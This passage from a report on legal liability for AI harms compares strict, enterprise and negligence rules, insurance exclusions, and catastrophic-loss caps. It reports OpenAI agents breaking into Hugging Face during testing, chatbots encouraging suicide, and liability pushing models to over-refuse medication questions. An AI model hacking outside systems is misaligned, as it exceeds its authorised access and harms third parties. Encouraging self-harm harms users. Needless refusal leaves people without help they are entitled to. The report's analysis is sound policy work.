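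Abraham and Sharkey think the harder problem is choosing between one liability rule for all AI and several. They reject three single rules as unworkable more often than not: treating all AI as a product, treating it all as a service under negligence law, and giving it all an immunity like the one that protects websites from liability for what their users post. They would use negligence, products liability, strict liability or a legislative scheme, depending on the setting.

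They worry that this goes against the history of tort law, which has moved over centuries from many special rules toward something closer to a single standard of care. Under a system of diverse rules, the developer of a general-purpose model could face one standard when the model summarizes a contract and another when it recommends a drug dose.

Logue's three conditions are one way to choose among the rules. He sorts mainly by the kind of harm, so enterprise liability would cover the drug dose but not the contract. Abraham and Sharkey would also consider how people use the system. The Institute for Law & AI also recommends strict liability for some AI harms, but it would consider lighter rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer, and gives future autonomous vehicles as its example. Logue treats cars in nearly the opposite way. An advantage of his approach is that nobody has to certify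 in advance that a car is safer.

Geistfeld's 2017 proposal shows what certification could involve. He would have protected a carmaker from design-defect claims if testing before sale showed that its autonomous vehicle was at least twice as safe as a conventional one and the carmaker warned buyers about the remaining risk. Abraham and Rabin thought this standard far too easy to meet, given forecasts that automation would prevent 80 to 90% of crashes. They compared it to excusing a chainsaw's badly designed trigger guard because the saw was twice as safe as one with no guard.

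### Whether insurers will cover the bill

Any version of enterprise liability requires companies that can pay, and most companies need insurance to do so. Abraham and Sharkey predict that this insurance will be available, based largely on the growth of cyber insurance, and they urge courts to anticipate similar growth when deciding AI cases. Evidence from 2026 is less encouraging, at least in the short run.

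Insurers are preparing to remove the coverage for AI-related damage that older business policies provide without mentioning AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites a report in *The Information* that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests by subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI-related damage. Approval allows an insurer to add the exclusion but doesn't require it, and CSIS expects the effect to arrive as companies renew their policies.

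Not all of the exclusions cover the harms Logue has in mind. Leung and colleagues describe a standard clause from Verisk, a company that drafts policy wording for insurers, which removes losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence" from general liability policies. Businesses usually rely on those policies when somebody gets hurt. The clause would plainly apply to a hospital chatbot that recommends the wrong dose, but less clearly to a surgical robot or the software that steers a car. Some insurers have filed much broader exclusions that could apply to those as well.

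Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, existing types of policy and exclusions, and concluded that insurers are sorting AI risk by peril rather than simply expanding or reducing cover. Munich Re has insured customers against declining model performance since 2018. Apollo ibott offers liability cover for autonomous systems, and the broker Marsh has worked with it on an autonomous vehicle program for Uber. The comparison relies on insurers' public statements, and the researchers treat their count of explicit cover as an upper bound. It still lends some support to Abraham and Sharkey's advice to consider bodily injury separately, since cover for vehicles seems to be developing while other insurers pull back from generative AI.

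CSIS reports that the new specialist policies pay only $25 million to $50 million per customer at most. That would cover most individual injuries, but a fault across a whole fleet could quickly exceed it. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic is paying a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

A robotaxi operator with thousands of separate claims a year can budget for them without an insurer, but a start-up that makes surgical robots can't. If enterprise liability took effect before affordable insurance was available, it might drive out small developers and leave the market to companies rich enough to carry their own risk, including some whose products were no safer.

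Enterprise liability could also make insurance easier to price. An insurer under negligence law has to predict both how many people will get hurt and what juries will think of the design, while under a no-fault rule with fixed benefits it has to predict only the injuries. Abraham and Rabin expected carmakers' costs to be steadier under their scheme than under ordinary products liability. Since injured people would file claims whether or not anyone was careless, insurers would also get some of the data on the frequency and size of AI losses that CSIS says they lack.

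The history of cyber insurance only partly supports Abraham and Sharkey's prediction. Cyber insurance also began with exclusions, in the late 1990s, and specialist policies followed in the 2010s, so the present retreat may be an early stage of the same process. But CSIS says that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify its customers' security. Insurers learned to price the risk but not to get customers to reduce it. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that insurance alone risks moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else will pay, unless liability depends on checks such as verifying that an AI system stays within its limits. For Logue, an AI insurance market that grew as large as the cyber market but could not tell careful developers from careless ones would solve the problem of compensation but not much of the problem of deterrence.

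## Where harm is diffuse, hard to trace or catastrophic

A car crash gives a claims office nearly all the facts it needs: a known victim, a known vehicle, a date, and medical and repair bills that show the size of the loss. Applying Logue's phrase "arising out of the use" depends on facts like these, and many harms from AI lack at least one of them. Sometimes the missing fact means that one of his three conditions fails. In other cases the conditions hold, but nobody can tell whether the AI system caused the injury, or nobody finds it worthwhile to investigate.

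### Losses too small to claim

Suppose a health app gives slightly wrong advice about a common drug, and 2 million people each suffer a day of nausea they would have paid $20 to avoid. The developer has caused $40 million of harm. All three conditions more or less hold, because the developer could have prevented the error cheaply, its customers knew nothing of the risk, and a large company can absorb the cost. But if a claim takes an hour to file, hardly anyone will file one, and the app's price will not reflect the harm.

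Logue's compensation statute would make claims cheaper but not free, so small ones might still not be worth filing. It could also make this problem worse by displacing class actions, which let lawyers combine small claims into one large enough to pursue. Congress could instead fine the developer an amount equal to the estimated total harm. That would deter the developer as well as paying victims would, since its incentive depends on how much it pays and not on who gets the money.

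### A missed diagnosis

Suppose an AI system misses a cancer on the scans of 100 patients. With a correct reading, 40 of them would have survived, but because of the delay only 25 do. The errors killed 15 people, but 75 died in all, and nobody can tell which 15 would otherwise have lived. Each of the 75 families can show only a 20% chance that the error caused the death.

In an ordinary lawsuit, a family must show that the error more likely than not caused the death, so none of the 75 families would recover. If "arising out of the use" includes every death that follows a misreading, the hospital and developer pay for 75 deaths when they caused 15. Paying each family a fifth of the full benefit would make the total correct, though each family would get too much or too little. Some American courts already take a similar approach by compensating patients for the lost chance of a better outcome.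 A claims agency could do the same if it had good figures on how much a delay reduces survival, which are easier to find for common cancers than for rare diseases.

Under negligence law, a plaintiff must also connect the injury to the careless part of the developer's conduct, for example by showing that a skipped safety test would have revealed the fault. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston who favors strict liability for advanced AI, argues that this will be difficult because AI models are opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax proof of causation when the carelessness is plain. In a 1962 case, a crewman had fallen overboard, and nobody noticed he was missing until more than five hours after he was last seen. The captain decided not to search for him. The court awarded full damages, though a search might well have failed.

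Ramakrishnan suggests, while calling the point speculative, that judges might dismiss more of these doubtful cases if they no longer had evidence of fault to rely on. This worry applies less to a claims agency, which can write leniency into its rules. Many states' workers' compensation laws, for example, presume that certain cancers in firefighters come from the job, without requiring a finding that anyone was careless.

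### When somebody else misuses the model

In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a novice learns enough from an excellent AI coding tutor to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and steal its contents. Ramakrishnan finds it implausible that the developer should pay merely for releasing the tutor. Logue's rule would not hold the developer liable, because stolen money is not a physical injury.

The case becomes harder if the pupil attacks a hospital's computers instead and a patient dies. Logue's 2019 plan charged carmakers even for crashes by drunk drivers, so a person's wrongdoing does not by itself free the maker from liability. It is unclear whether the death counts as "arising out of the use", but the condition about the cheapest deterrable cost avoider points fairly clearly to the pupil. The developer could prevent such crimes only by teaching everybody less, while the pupil could choose not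 to commit them and has the threat of prison as a deterrent. If the model had carried out the attack on the pupil's instructions, the case for charging the developer would be much stronger, because the developer could have built it to refuse.

Ramakrishnan's second case is closer to the kind Logue discusses. A university obtains a copy of a developer's model and carelessly fine-tunes it (trains it further on the university's own data) to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets a wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan accepts that the university may be liable but sees no reason to hold the developer liable if it had no grounds to suspect carelessness.

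The university is at least a deployer, so Logue's rule already applies to it, and a contract could make it bear the whole cost. A statute could also make the university liable for its own changes by defining it as a developer. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in 2025, counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a product as a developer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*.

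Ramakrishnan's point about insurance is harder to answer. The maker of a narrow system for reading scans can foresee roughly how people will misuse it. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that neither its developer nor an insurer can list them, let alone price the risks. Courts have refused on similar grounds to impose strict liability on makers of sound components that end up in defective products. It is therefore doubtful that developers of general models can meet Logue's insurability condition. Deployers seem more likely to meet it, since a hospital, for example, knows what it is using the model for.

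### A conversation followed by a suicide

Ramakrishnan contrasts two conversations. In one, a chatbot encourages a user to kill himself or endorses delusions that lead him to do so. In the other, a lawyer truthfully explains that he is researching AI liability, discusses hypothetical cases with the chatbot, and later uses factual information from it to end his life. Ramakrishnan thinks it plausible that the first user's estate should recover without proving fault. He doubts that any court would or should hold the developer strictly liable for the second death.

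Logue's rule covers physical harms "including" those from vehicles, medical AI and robots, so it could extend to deaths involving chatbots. The phrase "arising out of the use" would cover them if read literally. His conditions don't distinguish these cases well either, because fear of accident costs would not have deterred the users, and enterprise liability also makes companies pay for residual risk. The cause may also be disputed. In its answer to a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI pointed to a pre-existing mental illness.

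Ramakrishnan would instead add a malfunction rule to negligence law. A plaintiff who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without other evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it had been careful. This would help the first user's family nearly as much as strict liability would, but the lawyer's family would still have to show fault.

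### Benefits that the developer can't charge for

Ramakrishnan's main argument for negligence is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they cause although they receive only part of the benefit. Each year, a chatbot might provide $100 million in health benefits, earn its developer $20 million, and cause $30 million of harm through suggestions that are reasonable but wrong. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $10 million a year and withdraw the chatbot, at a net loss to society of $70 million. Under a negligence rule, the developer could keep offering the chatbot because it wouldn't be liable for harm from reasonable suggestions.

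Weil answers that governments should subsidize useful AI. But a general subsidy would not change how a developer has its model handle a single question about safe doses of a medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer to harm himself, the developer will make the model refuse such questions more often than it should. Only a subsidy for particular kinds of answers would correct this, and it is hard to imagine a government running one.

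Ramakrishnan cites vaccines as valuable products that liability probably drove off the market until Congress protected their makers. But the federal vaccine program also compensates injured people without proof of fault, using a tax on each dose. It is therefore as much a precedent for Logue's statute as for negligence, though a flat tax gives manufacturers little reason to make a safer vaccine.

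Much of this objection doesn't apply to the products Logue has in mind, because hospitals pay for surgical robots and passengers pay for rides. But an AI-only statute could discourage AI that is safer than what it replaces. If a human-driven car causes $1,000 of expected harm a year and its owner pays for $300 of that through premiums, a robotaxi that causes $400 of harm looks more expensive to run when its company pays for all of it. Logue's 2019 plan avoided this problem by covering both kinds of car.

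### Releasing too much and looking too little

Weil argues that negligence law cannot deal with dangers that no known precaution would remove, because courts examine how carefully a company carries out an activity, not whether it should do it at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees, because courts have said that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and a jury could say the same about releasing a model. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent.

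This is a good answer about the decision to release a model, but it barely addresses how much people then use the model. If release was reasonable, the developer pays nothing for the residual risk of each additional conversation, however trivial its purpose, so Logue's argument about activity levels still applies to use.

Negligence and strict liability can both discourage a company from investigating its own products, since a test that reveals a danger may help plaintiffs prove causation and win punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability could make this worse. A developer can offer a model through its own servers, which can log how people use it, or publish the model for anyone to run privately. Publishing carries more risk of misuse, but it also makes it harder for victims of an attack to prove which model the attacker used. Under a negligence rule, the developer at least has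 to worry that a jury will call publishing careless, whereas under strict liability nothing offsets the advantage of being hard to trace.

Scheduled benefits would presumably rule out punitive damages, removing one reason not to investigate, but they would not solve the problem of missing logs. Where injuries are easy to trace, as with robotaxis, a company that pays for all of them has a strong reason to study their causes. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability is not enough for general-purpose models, and that regulators or neutral experts need to check what developers are doing before anyone gets hurt.

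### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents created by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code, as Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. OpenAI had been testing an advanced model with few safeguards. According to press reports cited by Porcaro (2026) in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The data known to have leaked, answers to a test of hacking ability, were fairly harmless.

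The break-in had a known victim, an approximate date and, eventually, a known source. But nobody suffered a physical injury, and OpenAI had not given anyone bad advice, so the case falls on neither side of Logue's line. It also meets only some of his conditions. OpenAI was surely the party best able to prevent the break-in. The condition about consumers doesn't fit, because the victim was a technology company that can improve its own security and has good reason to. One break-in is insurable, but attacks by agents on thousands of companies in the same week might not be.

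Existing law has gaps as well. Products liability applies only to products that someone has sold or distributed, which Ramakrishnan notes excludes harm from a developer's internal use. Negligence law gives little protection against purely financial losses, and Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend it to cases where a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to find in an agent acting on its own. Weil warned in the same article that current law may hold nobody responsible when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted.

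The incident revived interest in strict liability. Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, compared advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, an "ultrahazardous" activity for which American law holds the operator liable however careful the operator was. He concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical harm, not stolen data. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Josh Hawley, a Republican, pressed for strict liability for developers. The bill he proposed with the Democrat Chris Murphy is milder. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities, which is close to a negligence standard.

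Democratic Representative Lori Trahan went further in October with a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue. The Trump administration also favored liability, but under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate."

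Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, raises three objections to strict liability: it might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and could push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The last is plausible because a developer that must pay for whatever its customers do with a model may prefer to do the work itself. On open-source AI, Ramakrishnan argues that once hacking skills are common among models, publishing a capable one may help defenders more than attackers. He also doubts that courts could draw a line around "abnormally dangerous" abilities, since finding flaws in code is useful to both attackers and defenders.

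Strict liability also requires someone who can be held liable. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that strict liability doesn't cover AI agents with no owner. Enterprise liability doesn't cover these agents either.

### Losses that nobody could pay

A company can lose only what it owns, so a large enough disaster makes any developer judgment-proof. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety programs. Under strict liability, if it were interested only in money, it would compare the costs in the fourth column.

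| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected total cost | Society's expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society needs the comprehensive program, but the developer chooses the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better, because a careful developer can escape liability altogether. On these figures, it helps only if a court would accept the advanced program as reasonable care. The developer would then adopt that program, since $50 million is less than $60 million. If the court would insist on the comprehensive program, the developer would be better off keeping the basic one and risking bankruptcy, so insolvency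 weakens negligence law too.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a remedy for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. It is modeled on the liability rules for nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable for these events up to a cap, nobody else would be liable, and developers would have to carry insurance. Trout takes part of the design from Logue's *Solving the Judgment-Proof Problem* (1993). Bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so a cap set well above the company's assets and backed by insurance increases the amount at stake.

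In the example, a cap of $50 billion would be enough if the premium matched the expected payout, because the comprehensive program would then cost the developer the least. Its total cost would be $250 million, compared with $300 million for the advanced program and $510 million for the basic one. The insurer would have to check which program the developer was running. Trout expects it to do so, because claims data on such rare events would be too sparse to set prices without inspections. Insurance would also counteract the winner's curse, in which the developers that race ahead are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger. A premium would make them pay for that danger in advance.

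Unlike Logue, Trout would hold only developers liable. This avoids having several companies insure against the same disaster, but it removes the incentive that Logue would give deployers. Trout also doubts that a liability cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it only to reduce their activity. Logue considers reducing activity that doesn't cover its costs one of the main purposes of liability, whereas Trout, like Ramakrishnan, worries about losing benefits that developers can't charge for.

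Nuclear power provides some evidence that insurance can improve safety. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants, and one insurer owned by the utilities requires its members to join an industry safety institute. That institute once got a utility's top executives removed by showing its unheeded warnings to the board and the regulator. The comparison with AI is imperfect. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also favors the nuclear model but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear by comparison. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what would count as an insurable "AI incident".

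A more immediate obstacle is that today's specialist AI policies pay at most $50 million, a thousandth of the cap in the example. Capping liability at what insurers can provide would satisfy Logue's third condition, but someone else would bear the rest of the loss. Trout would have the government cover risks that insurers can't. That would compensate victims, but unless the government charged developers for the coverage, the price of AI would again leave out the largest losses.
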